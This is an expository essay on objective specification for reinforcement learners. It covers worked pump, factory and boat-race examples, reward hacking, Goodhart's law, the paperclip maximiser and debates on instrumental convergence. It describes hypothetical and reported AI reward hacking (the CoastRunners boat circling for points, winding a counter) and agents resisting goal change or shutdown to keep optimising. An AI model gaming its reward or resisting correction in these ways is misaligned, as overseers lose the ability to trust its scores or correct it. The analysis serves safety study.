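# Specifying Objectives for Reinforcement Learners Without Language

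## How a reinforcement learner is given its objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it to control robots, to choose what recommender systems show people, and to play games, where programs such as AlphaGo have beaten human champions. According to the textbook chapter *AI Safety 101*, people supply a high-level account of what to do, and the system finds out by experiment how to do it. In the basic form of the method, that account consists only of the reward. Specifying an objective therefore means choosing the reward, which is only a proxy for what people want.

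### A pump and a tank

A reinforcement learner might run the pump for a house's water tank. Each minute it receives the tank's state (empty, half full or full) and picks one of two actions, pump or wait. A minute of pumping moves the tank up by one state, and once the tank is full, a float valve keeps it full. A reward function returns a number for every minute: −1 for pumping when the tank isn't full (electricity costs money), 0 for waiting when it isn't full, and +1 for any minute with a full tank. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. It learns by trying actions and adjusting the policy based on the rewards that follow.

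If only the next reward counted, the learner would never pump, since waiting brings 0 and pumping brings −1. What it maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write it in the standard way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, rₜ is the reward it gives at that step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When outcomes depend on chance, the learner maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

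If the tank starts empty and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pumping for two minutes and then having a full tank earns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 6.2. Never pumping earns 0, so the best policy fills the tank. If γ is 0.5, the same behaviour earns −1 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = −1, so the best policy never pumps and leaves the house without water. Because changing the discount factor changes the best policy even when the rewards stay the same, it is as much a part of the objective as the rewards are, though it looks like a technical setting.

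### What "non-linguistic" means

The words "tank" and "full" in that description are for the reader. The learner receives something like 0, 1 or 2 for the state, outputs 0 or 1 for the action, and gets a number back as its reward. It is non-linguistic in that nobody instructs it in words, it has not trained on human text, and it has no concept of its task beyond the reward. It may well form internal features that track the water level, because these help to predict reward, but it has no access to the fact that people drink the water. None of the language its designers use, in meetings or in code comments, reaches it. An agent built around a language model, by contrast, gets its task as a sentence and has already trained on a great deal of text about what people usually mean by such sentences.

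The numbers don't mean much by themselves either. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until it refers to a preference, in this case a preference for some policies over others. Replacing −1, 0 and +1 in the pump's reward function with 90, 100 and 110 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So a designer gives a non-linguistic learner only a ranking of ways to behave, and the learner has no background understanding to supply anything the ranking leaves out.

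### The true objective and its proxy

The household wants water at the tap, but the reward function is based on the reading from a float in the tank. The true objective is what the people want, whether or not it is written down, and a proxy is the measurable quantity that the learner maximises instead.

In a board game, the reward can nearly match the designer's aim. In an example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), the designer gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the rules of the game define winning. This is seldom possible outside games. The philosopher Travis LaCroix, who argues that reliable value alignment requires language, gives two of the reasons in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024). Some aims are difficult or impossible to express in a programming language, and some are too expensive to evaluate at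 regular intervals. For example, it is easy to write code that reads a water-level float but much harder to write code that detects whether a family is comfortable, and sending an inspector to check every minute would be too expensive.

Delay is another reason. A learner that gets its only reward after a long sequence of correct actions may never find that sequence, so designers add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer gives the pump's learner a bonus whenever the water rises, and the learner can also open a drain. It can then fill, drain and refill forever, collecting the bonus each time. Abel and Ho describe the same problem with a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but never penalises a slower day, so her best plan is to alternate between getting faster and getting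 slower. The known remedy, which they credit to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, is to assign every state a potential Φ and make the bonus the difference in potential, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). A fall in the water then cancels the bonus from the rise, up to discounting, and the best policy stays the same.

LaCroix adds that, for the trained system, the proxy is the objective. Before the field had its vocabulary for this worry, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". He had in mind a machine that plays war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country wants for itself, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything the country cares about, including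 its survival. The purpose people put into such a machine has to be the purpose they really have. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints the passage along with Wiener's other illustration, the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom has the clear objective of fetching water and pursues it until the boy is about to drown.

### Side effects, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

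Things can go wrong in ways that look alike from outside and call for different repairs.

Suppose the pump draws on a well that the house shares with its neighbours, and the learner empties the well while filling the tank. The household has the full tank it wanted, but the neighbours have no water. This is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and that the reward function does not count. The learner had no reason to avoid draining the well, or to prefer it, because its rewards were the same either way.

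In reward hacking, even a high score no longer indicates success. *AI Safety 101* gives the example of a cleaning robot that makes trash to collect the reward for throwing it away. The flaw may be in the rule, which here rewards putting trash in the bin when the owner wants a clean room. It may also be in the equipment. Rewarding a full tank is sensible, but if the water level is measured by a float that a splash can lift, a learner may discover that short, violent bursts of pumping score better than filling the tank.

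The boundary between side effects and reward hacking is not always sharp. In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022) points out that a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness could do so by destroying every source of mess: utensils, pets, children and their parents. The loss of the family could be called a side effect, because the kitchen really would be clean, or reward hacking, because nobody who asks for a clean kitchen wants it achieved that way. Either way, the reward function is at fault, and a better one would have ruled the behaviour out.

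In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward function is right. Suppose the designer rewards the learner for filling the house tank, and the house tank is blue at every training site. Filling the house tank and filling the blue tank earn identical rewards, so nothing in training favours one goal over the other. At a new site, where the house tank is grey and a disused tank is blue, the learner may fill the disused one, quickly and well. More varied training sites might have prevented this, but no correction to the reward function would have. LaCroix classes failures with a misspecified objective as "outer alignment" problems, and mismatches between a well-specified objective and the system's behaviour as "inner alignment" problems. The inner category is broader than goal misgeneralisation, as it also includes learners that get stuck on a poor policy because every small change to it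 scores worse.

Side effects and reward hacking are both related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *AI Safety 101* illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel. "Ceases" is too strong, since some measures still work quite well as targets, but the mechanism is general. As long as a factory makes ordinary nails, the count and the usefulness of the nails rise together. A search for the highest count favours plans that raise the count without making the nails more useful, and a search that covers more plans has more chances of finding one. Researchers have since formally defined what makes a proxy hackable.

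### Can one number express any aim?

In the cases so far, the designer picked a poor number when a better one was available. For some goals, there may be no good number to pick. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that there always is one. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives.

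Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute this. They work out what has to be true of a person's aims for it to hold. Their starting point is preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The preferences may be the designer's, and the designer may observe more than the learner does. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step and not on what came before. The aim has an exact translation into a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

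- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does when a coin flip mixes each of them with the same third option C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ that belongs to that step, and has no other effect.

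The first four axioms are the classic ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they already guarantee a reward of some kind. The reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far, but computing it may require remembering the entire past. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. With it, the value u of a step t followed by a history h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is again the discounted return.

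An ordinary safety limit can violate the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two plans with the same third plan, in the same proportions, leave the preference between them unchanged. Suppose the aim is to pump as much water as possible while keeping expected electricity use at or below 10 units. Plan A delivers 5 litres for 8 units. Plan B delivers 9 litres for 14 units, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each plan and a frugal plan C, which delivers 1 litre for 2 units. The mixture with A averages 3 litres for 5 units. The mixture with B averages 5 litres for 8 units, which is within the limit, so the preference reverses. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that under such a limit the only best policy may be one that randomises, whereas a single reward always has a best policy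 that does not. The paper also rightly notes that having many drives is no problem for the reward hypothesis if a fixed formula can combine them into one number.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, suppose that a designer divides the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly the acceptable ones optimal. For some combinations of task and environment, no such reward exists. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. The reason is easiest to see with two states and two actions, where the task is to take a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. But then taking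 action 1 in both states is optimal too, and the task forbids it. Abel and colleagues also found the problem in randomly chosen tasks. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every environment some of the sets had no matching reward.

Bowling and colleagues reply that such a preference violates their fifth axiom, and that a richer description of the state fixes the problem. If the state records the direction of the first move, a Markov reward function can reward repeating it. That seems right, and it shows that part of the apparent limit of reward comes from how little of the past the state records.

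Skalse and Abate identify aims that people actually have but that a Markov reward cannot in general express. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use; Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce an ordering based on several such quantities only if it is a weighted sum of them. Under a weighted sum, some saving of time always makes up for some added danger, so it cannot express "safety first, and speed only among equally safe policies". Aversion to risk causes a similar problem. A person may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and changing the rewards cannot in general build that caution into the return. Other aims concern what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the learner to avoid states from which it couldn't return, whether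 or not it ever does return. A designer can express this in any one known environment by listing the dead ends, but no ordinary reward function expresses it across all environments.

Whether a Markov reward can express an aim depends partly on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate concede that if the aim is one particular policy, with one fixed action per state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learners in complicated environments rarely reach the optimum, and the ranking of suboptimal policies then determines which policy they learn. Other ways of specifying goals avoid some of these limits. Abel and Ho list average reward, constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic formulas, among others. Markov reward remains the standard partly because it is convenient to compute with.

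None of these limits prevents a reward function from protecting the neighbours' well. If the state includes the water in the well, some reward function makes "fill the tank and leave the neighbours enough" the best policy, but the designer has to think of the well. The theorems concern whether a suitable reward function exists, not whether anyone can write it. Abel and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward whenever there is one, but it needs the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment as input. They also prove that a task expressible in each of several environments may have no single reward that works in all of them. Glukhov makes the same point in practical terms about his kitchen. Whenever the family gets a new kind of utensil, a parakeet or a toddler, a person has to check whether the old constraints still hold, and write new ones if they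 don't.

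## The paperclip factory: maximising a count of output

Specifying an objective looks easier for a factory than for a family kitchen. A factory makes a product that a machine can count, and the owner usually wants more of it. The best-known thought experiment about maximising a number, the paperclip maximiser, starts with such a count.

### Bostrom's paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thinks such a system need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He suggests this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The superintelligence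 would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

The resistance follows from Bostrom's view that a rational agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. An agent whose top goal is making paperclips has a reason not to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom makes this argument to reassure his readers, since by the same logic a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately give up its friendliness.

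In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom supported the example with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of goals.

Capping the goal doesn't obviously help. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of Bostrom's story in which the goal is exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, then counts them over and over because it is never certain that it counted correctly. Eventually it converts the solar system into counting equipment. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and counting carries no penalty, another count is always worth doing, even if it only raises the AI's confidence from 99.99%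 to 99.999%. A small penalty for each recount would stop this early, but the designer would have to think of adding one.

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, defines the agent's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the agent has to prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, but it doesn't have to find the best possible plan.

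Many readers think the story is about someone who told a machine to make paperclips and should have asked for something better. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention of the idea and reports that he has since said he had a different lesson in mind. In his version, the makers give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to a human. A better reward function could prevent the first problem but perhaps not the second, which resembles the pump that fills the blue tank. Bostrom's "big mistake" could be of either kind, but a factory controller rewarded for its output is a plain case of asking for the wrong thing.

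An early objection to the thought experiment was that a clever enough machine would see how silly its goal was. Keith Henson suggested that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, branch out into report covers, or reconsider sticking papers together at all. In the message *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied that the machine can learn everything it needs for the task while "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Henson's suggestion works only if the machine already gives weight to the purpose of a paperclip when making decisions, and a reward that only counts clips gives that purpose no weight.

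### One shift at an ordinary plant

The basic problem can arise without superintelligence. Suppose a controller divides a ten-hour shift between production, p hours, and upkeep, u hours. The machines make clips at a steady rate, so p can stand for the count, and the reward is p. But the owner values ln p + ln u, where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms make each extra hour worth less than the one before it, just as the first half-hour of upkeep might prevent a fire while the eighth hour is spent polishing brass. They also make upkeep indispensable, because ln u falls without limit as u approaches zero.

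| Production p, in hours (also the reward) | Upkeep u, in hours | True value, ln p + ln u |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Between 2 and 5 hours of production, the reward and the value rise together, so an owner who inspected the controller during this stretch would conclude that the count was a good proxy. Beyond 5 hours the value falls. At 8 hours it is back to 2.77, where it started, and beyond that the owner is worse off than at the start. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 hours raises the reward by less than 1% and lowers the value by about 2.3. Each further tenfold cut in upkeep lowers the value by roughly another 2.3, with no lower limit, and raises the reward slightly, though never above 10.

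If the controller's return covers enough later shifts, a good policy will include the upkeep that keeps the machines running, because broken machines make no clips. It will still leave out upkeep that doesn't increase the count, such as replacing the guard that protects an operator's hands or the filter that keeps solvent out of the river. The u in the example is best understood as upkeep of this second kind.

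### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, which are all the things a person cares about, and assume the following:

- The person's utility U rises with every attribute.
- The attributes draw on shared resources. Once those resources are in full use, more of one attribute means less of another.
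- The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L.
- The robot, their word for any AI system, changes the world gradually and in the end pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state under such a robot, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This is why the controller takes the last minutes of upkeep.

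The main theorem identifies when driving an attribute to its minimum is disastrous. Its condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, a robot optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below whatever level the designer hopes to keep, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. When the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could push to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

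The shift fits the theorem if the attributes are ln p and ln u. Neither can exceed ln 10, which is about 2.3. If their total must be at least 0, neither can fall below about −2.3, so the acceptable states lie in a bounded region. The same reasoning works for any other minimum total. ln u also has no minimum, so it can fall as far as the theorem requires.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical requirements, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition. As an attribute increases, a person gains less from spending further resources on it, until the gain is close to nothing. Many things people want are like this. The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the proxy includes those two.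 In the calculation, overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the two researchers tried as the proxy, so choosing a better pair would only have changed when utility dropped.

The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions, some of which an owner can change. If a separate crew did five hours of upkeep regardless of what the controller did, production and upkeep would no longer compete for the same hours. The controller could then run the machines all day, and the value would be ln 10 + ln 5 = 3.91, higher than any division of the single shift could achieve. If the owner valued production and upkeep at a flat rate, so that the true value was p + u, every division of the shift would be worth 10 and maximising production would lose no value.

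A complete proxy also limits the damage, even when its weights are badly wrong. The reward ln p + 0.1 ln u gives upkeep a tenth of its true weight, but its best policy still spends 0.91 hours on upkeep, for a true value of 2.11. Including upkeep isn't always enough, though. Under the reward p + 0.1u, an hour of production always adds more reward than an hour of upkeep, so upkeep goes to zero again. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an economic model with a similar trade-off, in which a firm's AI agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The score grows with the logarithm of the resources the agent diverts. Because returns diminish, an agent that also values profit can have a reason to stop diverting resources at some point. But the model also includes a loss that reduces business income without affecting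 how the agent values its score, so the agent still doesn't account for part of the harm.

The word "arbitrarily" seems to be the easiest part of the theorem to over-read. The theorem requires an omitted attribute that can become arbitrarily bad, and in the shift this comes from the choice of logarithms. If the true value were √p + √u, which also has diminishing returns, it would be 4.47 at 5/5 and 3.16 at 10/0, and it could get no worse. Real plants also have a worst case, though it may be an explosion. Engineers can also set a minimum for the omitted attribute, as operators of real plants do. An interlock that stops the machines until they have had an hour of upkeep would keep the logarithmic value at 2.20 or above. Even so, in a real plant as in the example, nothing in the count itself would make the controller stop.

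The owner could also change the reward as she goes. At 2/8, an extra hour of production is worth about 1/2 to her and an extra hour of upkeep about 1/8, so she rewards production. At 5/5, the best possible point, the two are worth the same and she switches the controller off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections like this bring steady improvement, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or stop her from intervening. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a lot of upkeep for a little more production, and the only way to guarantee no loss is never to turn it on. Holding every omitted attribute fixed, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects, also works in their model, but it requires a way to hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has listed. Correcting the reward similarly requires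 the owner to be looking at the upkeep.

### Quotas for people

Managers had this problem long before anyone trained a controller. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in which organisations reward one behaviour and hope for another. Universities, for example, hope professors won't neglect teaching but reward them almost entirely for research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Kerr's paper to support the point that seemingly minor changes to people's incentives often backfire. Kerr relies mainly on examples, so his paper is better evidence that this happens than of how often it does.

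The story of the Soviet nail factory, which made tiny nails or enormous ones depending on the quota, is weaker evidence. People usually trace it to a cartoon of a single gigantic nail in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, and they rarely cite any record of a real factory. The story probably survives because the complaint behind it was real. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were set in tonnes.

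The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned the complaint into a theory in 1991, in a paper on multitask principal–agent problems. A principal is someone who hires an agent to act for them. In their model, the agent divides his effort between several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. People don't mind working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed salary still does a reasonable day's work, and he has no financial reason to favour one task over another. Suppose he spends five hours of the ten-hour shift on production and five on upkeep because the owner asked him to. The owner then adds a small bonus for each clip. An hour of production now pays more than an hour of upkeep and takes the same effort, so in this simple version even a tiny bonus makes a worker who responds only to pay drop upkeep altogether. If upkeep is essential and nobody can measure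 it, the best bonus is zero, even though clips are easy to count.

Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay by output. It also gives a reason to let workers own their tools, since a worker who owns the machine pays for the wear on it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats reward specification as closely related to this economic problem, and cites Holmström and Milgrom. But the remedy doesn't transfer directly. A salaried worker still knows that the filters need changing, and he may not want a colleague to lose a finger. A controller that gets the same reward for every policy has nothing to learn from and might do anything. Shrinking the reward doesn't help either, since rescaling it, as with the pump, doesn't change the best policy. The nearest thing to a weak incentive is a limit on how hard the system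 optimises, which the paper traces to several works, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. In the plant, this would mean stopping the search for better schedules somewhere near 5/5.

### From a factory to a catastrophe

All the damage described so far comes from a bad schedule. The controller can choose only a number of hours between 0 and 10, and none of those choices would turn the Earth into paperclips. Bostrom's conclusion requires a system that can act far outside the schedule, and a reason to expect that it would.

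The reason is instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. A controller with a long horizon already has one in a weak sense, since it services its machines to make more clips later. Being switched off or running out of steel would also reduce later output. If a controller could affect these events, and could predict that it could, the same calculation that favours servicing the machines would favour preventing the shutdown. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals that suit almost any final goal includes self-preservation, preserving one's goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. People are obstacles to some of these goals, and their bodies and farmland are resources, so he argues that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe.

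The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tests this argument with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants Bostrom two assumptions that he thinks someone could reasonably doubt: that Sia has desires at all, and that, without careful planning, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then asks whether Sia is biased towards certain acts, meaning that she has a better than 1-in-n chance of choosing them from a menu of n acts. He finds that she tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later on. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and says the biases he does find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion.

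Much of Gallow's case depends on the difference between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

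This seems right about agents in general, but it weakens the paperclip example less. Fetching a quart of milk is a finite task, while a count of output has no natural end, since more steel can always be made into more clips. The count is also a goal that a business might give a machine, rather than one drawn at random. Defenders of Bostrom can therefore keep the example, but they must give up some of the claim that nearly any goal would be dangerous. Gallow also considers the reply that a superintelligence would give up little by gathering resources. He answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can say how much Sia would give up without knowing her desires. We do know what a paperclip maximiser wants. It would count forgone clips as losses, so it would still have to weigh the clips it could make today against the chance that a bid for more steel fails and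 gets it shut down.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, a step in the argument that both Bostrom and Gallow accept in some form. Rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, they argue, and an agent that drops the goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal of its own. An obvious reply is that the agent still has the goal just before dropping it, and can foresee the lost clips. So even if a rational agent may drop its goal, it doesn't follow that a system built to choose whatever leads to the most clips would do so.

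Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't imply dangerous instrumental convergence. This is probably a bigger problem for vague goals than for a count of paperclips, where promoting the goal can mean raising the expected number of clips.

The AI Frontiers essay raises a more empirical doubt. Peter Salib, one of its authors, has argued that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful version of itself because it could not ensure that the new version shared its goals. The essay also argues that systems trained to imitate human text tend to pick up roughly human goals, so the random draw is a poor model of them. It adds that the old worry returns when training optimises for results, as with the board-game program AlphaZero, whose strategies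 can be hard for people to understand. A non-linguistic learner is trained entirely by optimising for results, so any reassurance that imitation might offer does not apply to it.

### Does the learner want the reward?

The argument for catastrophe also assumes that training on a count produces a system that wants the count to be high. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes this, arguing that "reward is not the optimization target". In the kind of training he has in mind, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the learner, making whatever led up to the reward more likely in similar situations. If a controller starts an idle press and clips come out, it becomes more likely to start an idle press next time. This process doesn't require the controller to represent the reward, let alone value it above everything else. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their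 genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Suppose the controller could also reach the counter and wind it forward. If it treats the reward as its goal, it should wind the counter as soon as it understands how. On Turner's account, training has reinforced running presses, and a controller that has never touched the counter has no particular tendency to start. If it did touch the counter by accident during training, the reward would reinforce that too. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked that language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, which the training could strengthen. A learner without text starts with no such concept, so the concession doesn't affect his original argument for the learners considered here.

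None of this prevents the controller from neglecting upkeep. The controller that spends 9.99 hours on production doesn't need a goal to do so. More production brought more reward, so training made production more likely, and the resulting policy neglects the filters. Turner distinguishes seeking reward for its own sake from finding unintended ways to score well, and his argument is only about the first. It gives a reason to doubt that training would produce a controller that schemes to raise its score by any means available, which is one familiar route to Bostrom's catastrophe. A system that had come to value clips themselves, or some squiggle that went along with them in training, could still be dangerous, which is close to the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended.

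Turner's critics think his argument covers too few learners. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how far it applies, and cites the blogger gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which algorithms matter. Turner's original argument was about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Other methods learn a model that predicts the reward from each possible plan, then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. A controller of that type could choose to wind the counter forward without ever having tried it, as long as its model predicted the result correctly.

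## The boat race: rewarding points instead of finishing

A learner can raise a count without doing the intended job, even if it never tampers with the counter. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race motorboats around a course. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting around the course. In 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a reinforcement learner with those points as its reward.

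Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

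Clark, Amodei and their colleagues had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. On that benchmark, the circling boat would have counted as better than a human driver. The 20% figure is the only measurement they give, so their evidence is an anecdote about one agent in one game, but the boat's incentive to circle is easy to work out.

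### What the lagoon is worth

Suppose the lagoon pays 3 points at once and 3 more every 10 steps, for as long as the boat keeps circling. Racing pays nothing until the finish, 60 steps away, and then pays 50 points. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 a step, the two plans are worth:

Circling: 3 + 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + … = 3 / (1 − γ¹⁰) = 31.4

Finishing: 50γ⁶⁰ = 27.4

So circling is the correct solution to the problem as written. A boat that completes a few laps and then heads for the finish scores between circling throughout and going straight to the finish, so mixing the two doesn't beat circling.

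It's tempting to blame short-sightedness here, and to expect that a more patient boat would race. The opposite happens:

| Discount factor | Circling | Finishing for 50 points | Finishing bonus needed to beat circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 162 |
| 0.985 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 31.4 | 27.4 | 57 |
| 0.999 | 301 | 47 | 320 |

A low discount factor gives little weight to a finish 60 steps away, while a high one gives more weight to all the later laps in the lagoon. The bonus needed to make finishing worth more than circling is lowest, at about 53 points, when the discount factor is near 0.985, so a 50-point bonus is too small at any discount factor.

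A bigger bonus, above about 57, makes racing the better plan with a discount factor of 0.99, but the bonus needed depends on how quickly the targets reappear. If targets elsewhere on the map reappeared every 5 steps, it would have to be about 112. To choose a safe bonus, the designer has to know the most rewarding loop on the map before the learner finds it, and OpenAI didn't know there was a loop.

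### Paying for progress

Another option is to reward only finishing. Racing is then the best plan at every discount factor, but a boat that starts by steering at random may never cross the finish line. Reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, is meant for this situation.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported the classic failure of shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

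In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal changes the total reward for a step forward and a step back from −2 to +1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal's reward of 100. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in robot football, where a robot rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring may do best by touching the ball repeatedly.

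In Klassen's example, charging 3 for every step back repairs the bonus, because the round trip then costs 2 again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general, provided that the bonus F for a step from state s to state s′ is the difference in potential that would also cure the pump's fill-and-drain loop:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

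The factor γ makes the rewards cancel when the agent steps to a higher potential and back. If γ is 0.99, a step from potential 0 to potential 3 earns a reward of 2.97. Stepping back down gives −3, but one step later, so it is discounted to −2.97.

Longer trips cancel in the same way. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

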